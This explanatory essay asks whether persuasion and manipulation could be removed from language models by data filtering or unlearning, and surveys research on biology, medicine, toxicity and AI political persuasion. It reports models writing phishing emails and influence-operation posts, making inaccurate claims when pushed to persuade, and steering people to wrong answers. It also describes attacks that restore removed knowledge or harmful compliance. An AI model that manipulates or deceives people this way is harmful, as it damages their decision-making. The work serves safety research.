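# Whether persuasion and manipulation can be removed from language models as knowledge

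## What it would mean to remove persuasion as knowledge

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to write and converse from a very large collection of text. The text covers nearly everything people write about, including dangerous subjects, and developers have looked for ways to keep some of that knowledge out of the finished model. The two main methods are data filtering, which removes chosen text before the model learns from it, and unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it loses something it learned. Much of the safety research on both methods concerns hazardous science, especially biology that could help someone build a weapon.

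People also worry about models that manipulate, write propaganda or help swindlers. Whether a developer could make a model ignorant of these things in the same way, and leave it good at everything else, depends on what persuasion consists of. A persuader draws on facts and arguments, a sense of what the listener thinks and wants, manipulative tactics, strategy learned from what has worked before, and sometimes written know-how for a particular kind of campaign or scam. A developer might be able to remove some of these but not others.

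### Persuasion, manipulation and their organised forms

Persuasion is any attempt to change, through communication, what a person believes or does. A doctor who shows a patient a drug's trial results is persuading, and so is a salesman who invents them. Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening the target's ability to reason. A man who gets his sister to lend him money by making her feel guilty about her good job is manipulating her.

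Propaganda is persuasion aimed at the public on behalf of a cause or a government. It is usually one-sided and often repeated, as with wartime posters that show the enemy as vermin. An influence operation is an organised, usually covert campaign to shift the opinions or behaviour of a group. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) documents one in which operators, very likely in Russia, promoted a supposed expert institute in Israel. The institute's website carried copied academic articles and a "sovereignty" index that favoured Russia. The operators used ChatGPT to write social media posts about the institute, some of which appeared on accounts posing as ordinary users.

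Social engineering means deceiving a person into giving up access, money or information. Its everyday form is the phishing email, a fake message with a harmful link. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reprints one that the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote using an AI-compiled profile of the recipient. The email compliments a researcher on a recent paper about detecting phishing, proposes a collaboration and offers a link to the project details.

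Honest persuasion and manipulation are harder to separate than these examples suggest. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, define rational persuasion as giving people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. They count a model's output as manipulative when it is likely to sway someone, does so by exploiting mental shortcuts and biases or by misrepresenting information, and is likely to damage the person's decision-making. Deception, which plants a false belief, is a special case. On this view, the process of manipulation is harmful even if the victim ends up better off. Rational persuasion can also lead to harm, as when good dietary advice leads someone to develop an eating disorder. They concede that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice, and give the example of a fitness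 coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise but also shames the client's body.

Philosophers have not settled the matter either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into three families:

- **Bypassing reason.** Manipulation gets around the target's reasoning, often because the influence is hidden. This misses the teenager who nags for a new phone, since no parent fails to notice nagging. If one widens the account to cover every non-rational influence, it also takes in graphic warnings about smoking and a smart suit at a job interview.
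- **Trickery.** The manipulator induces a faulty belief, emotion or focus of attention, as Iago does to Othello. Nagging and peer pressure escape again.
- **Pressure.** Manipulation is pressure that stops short of coercion. This fits nagging well and Iago badly.

Some philosophers simply define manipulation as trickery or pressure, which covers the cases without explaining what they have in common.

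Manipulation is difficult to delete from a model in practice because a filter can only examine the words, and the same words can be fair in one case and manipulative in another. Making someone feel guilty is manipulative if the guilt is undeserved, but perhaps not if the person is planning something seriously wrong. A surgeon can truthfully quote either a 90% survival rate or a 10% death rate, and philosophers still disagree about whether choosing the more reassuring figure manipulates the patient.

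### How a model gains abilities and how developers take them away

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the first and largest phase of learning, the model predicts the next piece of a text, and an algorithm changes the weights slightly to make the correct continuation more likely. Over billions or trillions of examples, the model learns grammar, facts, styles and ways of solving problems without anyone writing rules for them.

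Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. Developers show it examples of good answers or use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. In one common version, the reward reflects what human raters prefer. This phase can teach a model things that no document states explicitly, because they earn reward. El-Sayed and colleagues note that training on human feedback can encourage models to tell users what they want to hear.

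Filtering happens before any of this. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a filter to remove weapons-related biology from training data. They used a language model to extract telltale terms from 24,453 specialist documents, then ran a text search that flagged every training document containing at least two of the terms. More than nine in ten documents were not flagged and needed no further check. The team trained a small classifier on about 198,000 labelled texts to score the flagged documents, and removed those that scored above a threshold. In the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining documents. They then trained new models from scratch on what was left. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing that this training took.

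Unlearning starts from a finished model and two collections of text: a forget set, which holds what the model should lose, and a retain set, on which it should stay as good as before. The simplest method runs learning backwards. Ordinary training lowers a quantity called the loss, which is small when the model gives the correct text a high probability. Gradient ascent raises the loss on the forget set instead. Done alone this tends to wreck unrelated abilities too, so developers usually balance the two aims, for instance by minimising

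L(retain) − λ · L(forget),

where L is the loss on each set and λ controls how hard to push the forgetting. Another method scrambles the model's internal activity whenever the unwanted subject comes up, by steering it towards random noise.

Knowledge that seems to have been removed may still be in the model. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that methods based on fine-tuning or simple weight adjustments typically mask an ability and leave most of the underlying mechanism intact. One sign of this is that a little further training, sometimes on harmless and unrelated text, brings the lost material back.

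### Knowing that, knowing how and being inclined

Filtering and unlearning both start with text marked for removal. They suit knowledge found in particular texts, such as the properties of a virus, but a skill may not be confined to particular texts.

The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle made the classic case that knowing how to do something, such as swim, is a different kind of thing from knowing a fact, such as that Turin is in Italy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out the main arguments. One is that no list of truths would turn a stupid player of a game into a clever one. Another is that skill comes in degrees and improves with practice, while a person either knows a fact or doesn't. Ryle's best-known argument is a regress. If acting intelligently required first considering a truth about how to act, then considering that truth intelligently would require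 first considering another, and so on, and nobody would ever get started.

Stanley and Williamson (2001), in *Knowing How*, replied that know-how is a kind of factual knowledge. On their account, someone who knows how to swim knows that some particular way of moving is a way to swim. They stop the regress by pointing out that only intentional actions draw on know-how, and that people often bring a truth to mind without intending to, as a driver does when braking at a red light.

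The obvious objection to the factual view is that a beginner can know the relevant truth about swimming and still be unable to swim. For example, an instructor might point to a swimmer and correctly tell the beginner, "that is a way you could swim". Defenders answer that the swimmer must grasp this truth in a practical way, which critics find obscure or even circular. The philosopher Carlotta Pavese has tried to clarify the idea by comparing practical knowledge to a computer program, which breaks a task into steps that the system can already carry out.

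A developer does not need to settle this philosophical debate, because the goal on either view is to remove the ability to persuade. On Ryle's view, that ability is not a set of facts, so there are no facts to delete. Stanley and Williamson hold that it is knowledge of a fact in a special, practical form, which may remain even after the sentences stating the fact are deleted.

There is some evidence that language models show a similar split. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) estimates how strongly each of 5 million pretraining documents influenced two models' answers to factual questions and simple mathematical ones. The answer to a factual question appeared among the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% of the time for the larger one. The answer to a mathematical question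 almost never did. The influential documents for those questions demonstrated a method instead, and a document that helped with one problem tended to help with others of the same type. So facts seem to be tied to particular documents in the training data, while skills are spread over many. The study tested only arithmetic, slopes and linear equations, though, so extending the result to persuasion is a guess, though a reasonable one. Barez and colleagues claim more broadly that knowledge is usually localised in a model while capabilities emerge from many pieces of knowledge working together, but they mostly argue for this rather than measure it.

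A model's capability, or what it can do when it tries, also differs from its propensity, or how often it actually does it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) measured propensity by counting manipulative cues in a model's conversations, both when the model was instructed to use them and when it was given only a hidden goal to pursue. It measured efficacy separately, as the change in what participants believed or did. Removing knowledge targets capability, so it may be the wrong remedy for a model that flatters people too often. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise knowledge and much less well on propensities.

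### The separability test

Whether a developer can remove an ability as knowledge comes down to four questions:

1. Does the ability come from a small, identifiable part of the training text?
2. Can developers disable it without harm to other abilities?
3. Is it costly to relearn?
4. Is it hard to supply in the prompt, or to rediscover?

Each of the four answers is a matter of degree, but four clear yeses would mean that the ability behaves like a body of facts. If the ability has no identifiable source, the developer has nothing to filter. If it is entangled with other abilities, removing it also damages them. If the model can easily relearn it, or can be given the missing information in the prompt or through a search, a determined user can restore it after the developer removes it. Relearning matters most for models whose weights anyone can download, or that a company lets its customers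 train further. Supplying the missing information is a concern for every model.

The first example is a laboratory protocol, such as the written procedure for altering a particular virus. It appears in a limited number of papers and manuals, full of terms that rarely occur elsewhere, so a filter can find it. A model without it can still write poems, fix software and explain how vaccines work, although a crude filter will also remove some harmless biology. Relearning the protocol requires the right documents, which are expensive to assemble. O'Brien and colleagues note that the datasets and tests from which they drew their biology material cost more than $200,000 to make, and that genuinely dangerous material would probably be harder to collect. The answer to the fourth question is the weakest yes. A user who already has the protocol can paste it into the prompt, and the filtered models could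 use such information. A user who lacks it would find it harder to work out, since that may take experiments as well as thought. But Barez and colleagues warn that a capable model may rebuild some of what it lost from the harmless science it kept.

A language model does not learn to write flattering letters from a small set of texts. Flattery appears in novels, dedications, job applications, sales copy and thank-you notes, and no list of telltale terms would catch it, because praise is flattery when the writer does not mean it, and the text seldom shows that. Disabling the ability would also do damage, because a flattering letter to a rich uncle and a sincere letter of thanks both require knowing what he is proud of and how to put it gracefully. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, measures against manipulation in general will probably cause this sort of loss by limiting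 useful educational, emotional and commercial applications. A model that can still write politely could probably relearn flattery from a handful of sample letters. A user could also get the letter without retraining the model, by adding a line to the prompt that tells it to praise the uncle's roses, admire his judgement and exaggerate.

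## What removal achieves for scientific facts and for toxic language

Some researchers have tried to remove scientific knowledge from language models. Others have tried to remove abusive language or the tendency to comply with harmful requests. Their methods were similar, but their results differed. None of these experiments measured how well a model persuades, so they apply to persuasion only by analogy. They still give a fair idea of what makes removal work.

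### Biology, one document at a time

The strongest result in favour of removal comes from O'Brien and colleagues' biology filter, which used a list of telltale terms and a classifier. Each model they trained had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on about 550 billion tokens, which are words and word fragments. The last 50 billion tokens came in a final phase rich in instructional and specialist writing.

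One model was trained on unfiltered data. Another was trained with the strictest filter throughout, which removed 9.36% of the documents in the final phase. AGentler filter kept biology documents that the classifier classified as harmless in that phase, and removed only 4.96%. The filtered models were trained on a little of their remaining text more than once, so that all the models had the same amount of training.

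The team tested the models with a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is harmless in itself but close to weapons work. Guessing was a problem, because always picking the longest answer scores 46%, against 25% for choosing at random. The team therefore dropped the questions that other models could get right from the answer options alone, and made a second version in which the model judges each answer separately. On the remaining multiple-choice questions, the unfiltered model scored about 44% and the gently filtered one about 34%. On the second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering had little effect on the other abilities tested. The gently filtered model scored 44.7% on a broad exam of general knowledge, against 45.7% for the unfiltered model, and did no worse on tests of common sense.

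Next, the team tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology by training them on 305 million tokens of specialist papers over 10,000 steps, where a step is one round of adjustments to the weights. This took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and the filtered models resisted the training throughout. Earlier safeguards, which developers add to a finished model, typically fail within a few hundred steps. The team compared filtering with one such safeguard, circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal activity when a harmful subject comes up. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia text undid circuit breaking, but it did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the biology.

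O'Brien and colleagues are cautious about how much protection this gives. Someone who can run a hundred steps of training can usually run several thousand more at little extra cost, so the protection depends on how hard it is to obtain specialist text, which varies by subject. Someone who wanted to restore a model's ability to write sales letters could easily find sales letters to train it on.

The team tested whether models could answer 1,000 hard questions based on the abstracts of biology papers when given the missing information in the prompt. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking stopped models from using the abstract, but no defence or combination of defences worked against an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the abstract.

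They also tried training models on false biology, hoping that wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than ignorance. It didn't help, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous questions, perhaps because even wrong biology taught them the vocabulary.

### Medicine, one word at a time

Filtering whole documents discards useful text when only a sentence or two is unwanted, as when an article about growing vegetables without soil mentions *E. coli* once. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping related subjects such as biology. Medicine stood in for dangerous abilities, because they could not afford to train models large enough to show such abilities.

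To label the tokens, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity down into features with roughly readable meanings, such as "references to health and medical information". About 600 features were medical. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them, or if it activated one and stood next to a token already labelled medical. The second rule catches whole phrases, such as "insert the catheter". Running this tool over an entire training corpus would take too much compute, so they used its labels to train a small classifier that takes less compute to run. During pretraining, they either kept the medical tokens in the text without training the model to predict them, or replaced them with a blank.

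Blanking out the tokens worked best. For the largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, an unfiltered model would need only one seven-thousandth of the compute to predict medical text equally well. With whole documents filtered instead, it would need about one-thirtieth. The models with token filtering scored near chance on two medical exams, and one filtered model explained that bone cysts "are a type of bacteria". On most other subjects, the models with token filtering held steady, with a slight loss in biology.

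The effect grew with model size across the range Rathi and Radford tested. They warn that this may not continue, since a much larger model might learn a lot from the few passages that aren't removed.

Rathi and Radford's introduction lists running disinformation campaigns among the abilities a developer might want to prevent while keeping the ability to write good prose. But their classifier only detects whether a token belongs to the subject of medicine. They admit that this is a proxy. They would prefer to remove any text that makes the model better at the unwanted task, and some of that text contains no forbidden knowledge. The proxy was good enough for medicine because most of the text that helps a model answer medical questions is written in medical language. Disinformation campaigns have a little jargon that a classifier could find, but their output is paragraphs about immigration,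 vaccines or the price of bread, and it is hard to say which words in them a classifier should mark.

### Toxic language

Toxic language, such as insults, slurs and abuse, looks like an easy target for a filter, since classifiers can recognise a lot of it and few people would miss it. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model trained on less of it is easier to keep from producing it.

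They trained a series of models, each with about a billion weights, on the same amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for its abuse. The posts made up between 0 and 25% of the training data. They then tried to make each model less toxic with an instruction in the prompt, preference training (which teaches the model to favour better answers over worse ones), and steering. Steering means finding the direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to toxicity, and pushing the activity the other way while the model generates text.

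The table gives toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, on one of the two tests for a model trained on clean text and one trained on text that was 10% 4chan.

| Treatment | Clean text only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the one trained without it, but after any of the treatments it was less toxic. Weak steering reduced both models' general language ability by about the same small amount, so the comparison is fair for that treatment. Strong steering did more damage to the 4chan model, which makes its very low toxicity score less impressive. The steered models became more toxic again when 4chan made up more than about 10% of the training data.

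Li and colleagues explain this by how a model stores concepts. A network has to represent more concepts than it has independent directions available, so concepts share space. If each concept *i* has a direction *v*ᵢ of length one, its entanglement is its largest overlap with any other concept:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j ≠ i.

In a toy network with twelve features and four dimensions, a feature that was rare in the training data was heavily entangled with others, and became less so as the team added examples of it. A model trained on little abusive text would then represent abuse in a way that is entangled with other features, so suppressing it would disturb unrelated things. The link from the toy network to real models is loose, but the team found that simple classifiers could detect toxicity more accurately from a model's internal activity when the model had been trained on 4chan.

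In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found something similar for harmful requests. They scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 and trained models with 1.7 billion weights on different selections. After the usual training in refusing harmful requests, all the models nearly always refused them. But after further training on school mathematics, the model trained on unfiltered text complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, and the one trained only on the safest pages complied with 43.8%.

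Adding text about the harmful material helped. When the team included versions of the milder harmful pages rewritten with context and warnings, the figure fell to 33.6%. Adding dialogues in which someone refuses a harmful request, on subjects that included fraud, deception and disinformation, brought it down to 25.1%. With essays explaining why such requests are wrong, it reached 20.0%. Maini and colleagues conclude that a model that has never seen unsafe material doesn't learn how to respond to it.

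O'Brien and colleagues attacked two of these models, one filtered and one unfiltered, in other ways, with and without extra defences. Filtering made it only slightly harder to retrain the models to comply, and considerably easier to get them to comply by filling the prompt with examples of an assistant doing as it is told.

### Why the results differ

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise knowledge but not on propensities, which would explain both their success and these failures. Scientific and engineering facts come from a small share of the training documents, while a model can be abusive, or try to comply with harmful requests, without any particular knowledge. They think a model may need some familiarity with such behaviour to avoid it.

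They rightly present this as a conjecture, since it compares experiments that used different models, data and tests. The biology questions check whether a model knows the answer, while tests of harmful compliance mostly check whether it tries to give one. A model could easily do worse on both kinds of test, agreeing more readily to help with a weapon but having nothing useful to offer. None of these studies tested persuasion, which fits neither description very well. A model can be good or bad at persuading, so persuasion isn't just a propensity, but it isn't a precise fact either.

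Rathi and Radford offer a more specific explanation of part of the difference. They trained their filtered models to refuse health questions while still answering ordinary ones. The model trained with blanks in place of medical tokens refused about twice as many health questions as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the others. This seems to contradict the work on toxicity, but they suggest that the model only had to tell words it had trained on from words it hadn't. In support, they found that filtered models were poor at telling one removed field of medicine from another, such as neurology from infectious disease. The same method doesn't work for abuse, because insults consist largely of words the model has seen in harmless sentences.

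### Unlearning needs a different target for each

Unlearning runs into the same difference. The method that steers a model's activity towards random noise is called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU, and is a standard one for hazardous knowledge. It changes the model's weights so as to minimise

L = L_F + α · L_R,

where L_F is the loss on the forget set, L_R is the loss on the retain set, and α sets how much weight to give to preserving other abilities. The two parts are

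L_F = average over forget texts of Σₜ ‖M_new(t) − c·u‖²

L_R = average over retain texts of Σₜ ‖M_new(t) − M_old(t)‖².

Here M(t) is the model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, when it reads token t. The vector u is a direction picked at random, and c sets how far to push. When the model reads about a dangerous virus, L_F pushes its activity towards a meaningless point. When it reads an ordinary encyclopedia article, L_R keeps the activity where it was in the original model. Barez and colleagues report a finding that much of the effect comes from the noise this injects whenever a dangerous subject comes up, not from loss of the knowledge. That would help explain why the knowledge comes back so easily. In the medical experiments, the largest model that had undergone RMU needed about one-thirteenth as much retraining to catch up with an unfiltered model as a model with the medical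 tokens blanked out did.

Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, tried to use one formula to remove both scientific facts and toxic language from four models of 7 to 8 billion weights. A formula designed for removing dangerous knowledge reduced toxicity by only 2 to 3% when they applied it to toxic text.

So they designed another forget loss. At several layers of the network (a model processes text in a series of layers, each working on the output of the one before), they trained a simple classifier to separate toxic from harmless text, which gave them a toxicity direction dᵢ for each layer i. They then minimised

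L_F = average over toxic texts of Σᵢ (Mⁱ_new · dᵢ)²,

where Mⁱ_new is the activity in layer i at the last token of the text. The loss is zero when the activity has no component along the toxicity direction. With nine layers spread through the network, this cut toxicity by 6 to 24%, depending on the model.

In the model that Atil and colleagues examined most closely, the toxicity direction in one layer usually had little in common with the direction in another, and within a layer it involved a great many dimensions. This explains why one target was not enough. Factual recall is more orderly, according to earlier work they cite, because information about the subject of a sentence gathers at particular words and in particular layers.

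Even the better method left most of the toxicity in place. Removing knowledge is also still an unsolved problem. The method that Atil and colleagues designed for dangerous knowledge beat earlier ones on three of four models, but on the fourth, Llama 3.1, its combined score for forgetting and for keeping other abilities fell to zero. Still, a developer who wanted to unlearn manipulation could not just collect manipulative letters and apply RMU, because they would first have to find out how the model represents manipulation.

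### Skills may rest on information too

An older line of evidence concerns where abilities come from in the first place. The 2024 study by Ruis and colleagues, which traced factual answers to particular documents and mathematical ones to demonstrations of a method, relied on a technique called influence functions. The exact way to measure a document's influence would be to delete it, train the whole model again and see what changes. That is hopeless for millions of documents, so the technique estimates the result:

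influence of x = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ).

Here θ stands for the model's weights. ∇L(x, θ) describes how training on document x would change them, ∇f(θ) describes how the answer depends on them, and H, a matrix of second derivatives, corrects for how changes in different weights interact.

The team asked each of two models, with 7 and 35 billion weights, 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. Documents that influenced the answer to one mathematical question tended to influence the answers to others, but this was hardly true of factual questions. Individual documents also usually had much less influence on mathematical answers than on factual ones, per unit of information in the answer. If other skills work the same way, deleting a few thousand demonstrations of a skill will achieve little, because the remaining ones teach the same method.

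Barez and colleagues extend the point by ranking what is hard to remove. The effect of a particular training example is fairly easy to remove. General knowledge that many documents repeat is harder, and knowledge whose danger depends on who is asking is harder still. The hardest to remove is an ability that arises when several basic skills combine, as when a model uses both its understanding of language and reasoning to solve a problem. There may be no specific training examples that produced such an ability. They add that removing knowledge can create blind spots, since a model that no longer understands security flaws may also fail to notice and avoid them.

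Other researchers argue that many skills depend on information that a developer could remove like any other. Writing a program in Python requires knowing Python's syntax. Writing a function that calls itself requires a pattern that a model would have to reinvent if it had never seen it. A developer might therefore disable a skill by removing a few pieces of information that the skill requires and that are hard to rediscover. The medical experiments fit this view quite well, since answering a patient's question is a skill of sorts, and the filtered models lost it along with the medical vocabulary. This approach is weaker against more capable models, which can work out more of the missing information for themselves.

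There is also recent evidence that unlearning can separate abilities that overlap heavily. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, looked at subjects such as computer security, where defenders and attackers use the same terms and much the same reasoning. The method starts from legitimate requests that closely resemble the harmful ones. It records the model's internal activity on them and finds the small set of directions, V, that accounts for 95% of that activity. It then builds a projector

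P = I − VVᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix. P turns anything lying along those directions into zero. Every change to the weights, ΔW, passes through this projector, so for legitimate activity h within V the effect is ΔW·P·h = 0. The model can then unlearn the harmful text in the remaining directions. There was plenty of room. In the layers that Ronchetti edited, the legitimate requests took up only 8% of the dimensions on average.

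The share of harmful requests that one model with 4 billion weights complied with fell from 22.5% to 3.9%, and the model still handled all the matching legitimate requests. On another model, the share fell only from 30.6% to 23.3%. These figures again measure compliance, so they don't establish that either model lost the skill. A variant that edits the weights in a single calculation lowered scores on a test of hazardous security knowledge from 38.4% to 31.5% on one model and from 41.1% to 39.1% on another, where guessing would score 25%. The changes survived 100 steps of retraining, a far milder test than the 10,000 steps in the biology experiments.

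To work on persuasion, the method would need pairs of requests, one manipulative and one honest, that the model can tell apart. A request to exploit a software flaw differs from a request to repair it, but a request for a sincere thank-you letter to an uncle may differ from a request for a flattering one only in what the sender thinks of him.

### On which side persuasion falls

Biology and medicine, where removal has succeeded, each have their own vocabulary, which ability in the field depends on and most other work doesn't need. Persuasion as a whole has none of these features. It uses ordinary words, so a model could not learn to recognise it as unfamiliar.

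But removal may work better for some parts of persuasion than for others. Instructions for running a network of fake accounts look rather like a laboratory protocol. Working out what a listener wants looks more like the mathematical procedures, which a model learns from many documents. A readiness to flatter or frighten people resembles toxicity, and the experiments on toxicity suggest that hiding all examples of this behavior from a model might make the behavior harder to control.

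A filter can find individual facts, and a model that knew nothing about vaccines would argue badly about them, whichever side it took. But it would also be useless to anyone with an honest question about vaccines. How much this matters depends on how much of a model's persuasiveness comes from the facts and arguments it can produce.

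## Facts and arguments as the main source of persuasive power

The best evidence on how language models change people's minds comes from three British experiments. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, had 76,977 adults talk about politics with one of 19 models. The conversations covered 707 political positions, and the team checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made. They concluded that models persuade mainly by producing a lot of information quickly. If they are right, a developer who wanted to remove this ability to persuade would have to start by removing ordinary facts about tax, health and migration.

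### Measuring a change of mind

Participants first rated their agreement with a position on a scale from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. Then they chatted with a model that had instructions to argue for that position. They could leave after two turns without losing their fee, but on average they stayed for seven, which took about nine minutes. Afterwards they gave their ratings again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The persuasive effect is

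effect = average final rating after persuasion − average final rating in the control group,

with an adjustment for where people started. If one group ends at 58 and the other at 49, the effect is 9 points. That average could come from many people shifting slightly or from a few changing their minds completely.

The team counted claims by having GPT-4o extract every checkable statement, then used a version with web search to rate each one for accuracy. Two professional fact-checkers did the same for 198 messages. Their results correlated with the models' at 0.87 for the number of claims and 0.84 for accuracy. All 198 messages came from one version of GPT-4o, so it is less certain that the method works as well for the other models.

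### What made the models more persuasive

The table shows how much each change added to the effect.

| Change | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing in pretraining | +1.59 |
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o by OpenAI | +3.50 |
| Prompt to use information, against a basic prompt | +2.29 |
| Tailoring to the participant | +0.43 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, open models | +2.32 |
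| Choosing replies with a reward model, commercial models | +0.63 |
| Imitating successful dialogues, open models | +0.26 (not significant) |

The figure for computing comes from a straight line fitted to the persuasive effect against the logarithm of the computing used, so a hundredfold increase would add about 3.2 points. Hackenburg and colleagues put the starting level at 10.6 points for the leading models of the time. Two versions of GPT-4o, probably the same size, differed by more than 3.2 points because OpenAI had post-trained them differently.

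The team also gave each model one of eight prompts at random. The basic prompt, which only told the model to be as persuasive as it could, had an effect of 8.34 points. The prompt to provide facts and evidence had an effect of 10.60 points, about one point more than the next best. Prompts to use moral reframing or deep canvassing, two techniques with a good reputation among campaigners, did worse than the basic prompt. Moral reframing presents a position in terms of the listener's own moral values. In deep canvassing, the persuader draws out the listener's views before arguing.

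The team tried three ways of tailoring messages to participants, and none added more than a point. They put the participant's initial opinion and reasons in the prompt, trained models on conversations that included personal details, and used such details to choose between replies. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-4 with personal information about its opponents beat human debaters 64.4% of the time, excluding ties, but this compares a tailored model with people, so it can't show how much the tailoring contributed.

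For imitation, the team trained open models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment, which made no significant difference. For selection, they trained a version of GPT-4o, the reward model, on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of a small model with 8 billion weights from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the older version of GPT-4o.

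The small model's weights didn't change when the reward model chose its replies, so it could already write the more persuasive replies, and the reward model only had to pick them out. This makes it less likely that deleting examples of skilled persuasion would remove the ability. The failure of imitation is weaker evidence for the same conclusion, because these models had already read a huge amount of persuasive writing in pretraining. Another 9,000 examples might add nothing even if the earlier ones had been essential.

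### More claims, more persuasion

The information prompt produced the most checkable claims. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 per conversation with it, and fewer than 10 with the other prompts. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared the averages for the eight prompts, each extra claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. The correlation was 0.76, but its 95% interval was wide, from 0.05 to 0.99, as expected with only eight prompts to compare in each round of conversations. The interval for the 0.30 estimate was much narrower, from 0.23 to 0.38.

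The team also selected the 500 conversations they predicted would be most persuasive, given the model, prompt and training. The effect in these was 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. These conversations contained 22.1 claims on average, compared with 5.6 across all conversations. At 0.30 points each, the extra claims would account for about 5 of the 6.5 points by which their effect exceeded the average.

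The same calculation explains little of the reward model's effect. The reward model added only 1.15 claims per conversation to the open models' output, which should be worth about a third of a point, but it added 2.32 points. Most of that gain must have come from something else, such as which claims the model made or how it presented them.

Accuracy usually fell as persuasion rose. Overall, 81% of claims were more accurate than not. For the newer GPT-4o, the share was 78% with other prompts but 62% with the information prompt. In the 500 most persuasive conversations, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate.

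The falsehoods don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When the team told one large model to make up information, its claims became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. Imitation training made the open models' claims more accurate without changing how persuasive they were. The most likely explanation for the falsehoods is that a model pushed to produce more claims runs out of good ones.

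### Whether the information does the work

The team assigned prompts at random, so the extra persuasion can be attributed to the information prompt, but not necessarily to the claims it produced. A model that has to supply evidence may also write longer replies, sound more expert and make fewer vague appeals. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* points out that the successful chatbots were also calm, acknowledged people's concerns and connected their arguments to widely shared values.

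A more direct test is to stop models from using facts. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had models argue for a leading candidate in American, Canadian and Polish elections. The models mostly used relevant facts and evidence, and rarely used sophisticated psychological techniques. When the researchers instructed them not to use facts and evidence, the models' persuasive power fell by more than half, PsyPost reports. This is good evidence that facts matter, but some of the effect remained, and the models still knew the facts they were told not to use.

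An attempt to repeat the result for the information prompt was less successful. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) used the same prompt with newer models on two American issues and measured the share of people who ended up on the chatbot's side. On university fees for illegal immigrants, the information prompt raised that share by 19.6 percentage points, compared with 21.0 for a plain request to persuade. On the minimum wage, it raised the share by 13.9 points, compared with 13.3 for the plain request. The information prompt made Claude and Grok more persuasive but made GPT-4.1 considerably less so, with a rise of 12.7 points compared with 17.1 for the plain request.

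One possible explanation is that newer models already supply plenty of facts without being told to, so an information prompt no longer adds much. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a newer model made 2.01 checkable claims per message, nearly three times the 0.70 in the British experiments. The comparison is rough because the older figure is an average over many models and prompts.

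Confidence is another possible source of persuasive power. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paired each quiz taker with a persuader who tried to steer them to a right or a wrong answer. Human persuaders earned money for succeeding, and quiz takers for answering correctly. People followed Claude 3.5 Sonnet 67.5% of the time and human persuaders 59.9%. The gap was wider when the persuader argued for the wrong answer (45.7% against 35.4%). A second model, DeepSeek v3, was significantly more persuasive than people only when arguing for the wrong answer.

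Claude wrote about five times as many words as the human persuaders. But when Liu and colleagues analysed several features of the messages together, the only one that helped explain Claude's advantage was its use of words such as "completely" and "totally". They caution that they counted words without looking at how the persuaders used them, and that such words may correlate with other features of the text.

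How well facts and arguments persuade also depends on whether the listener trusts the speaker. In the quiz, people who had clearly seen through one of Claude's false arguments followed it less afterwards, and its lead over human persuaders shrank by about a point with each question. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that ChatGPT persuaded people less about economics when they thought it was politically biased.

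### Experts who type slowly

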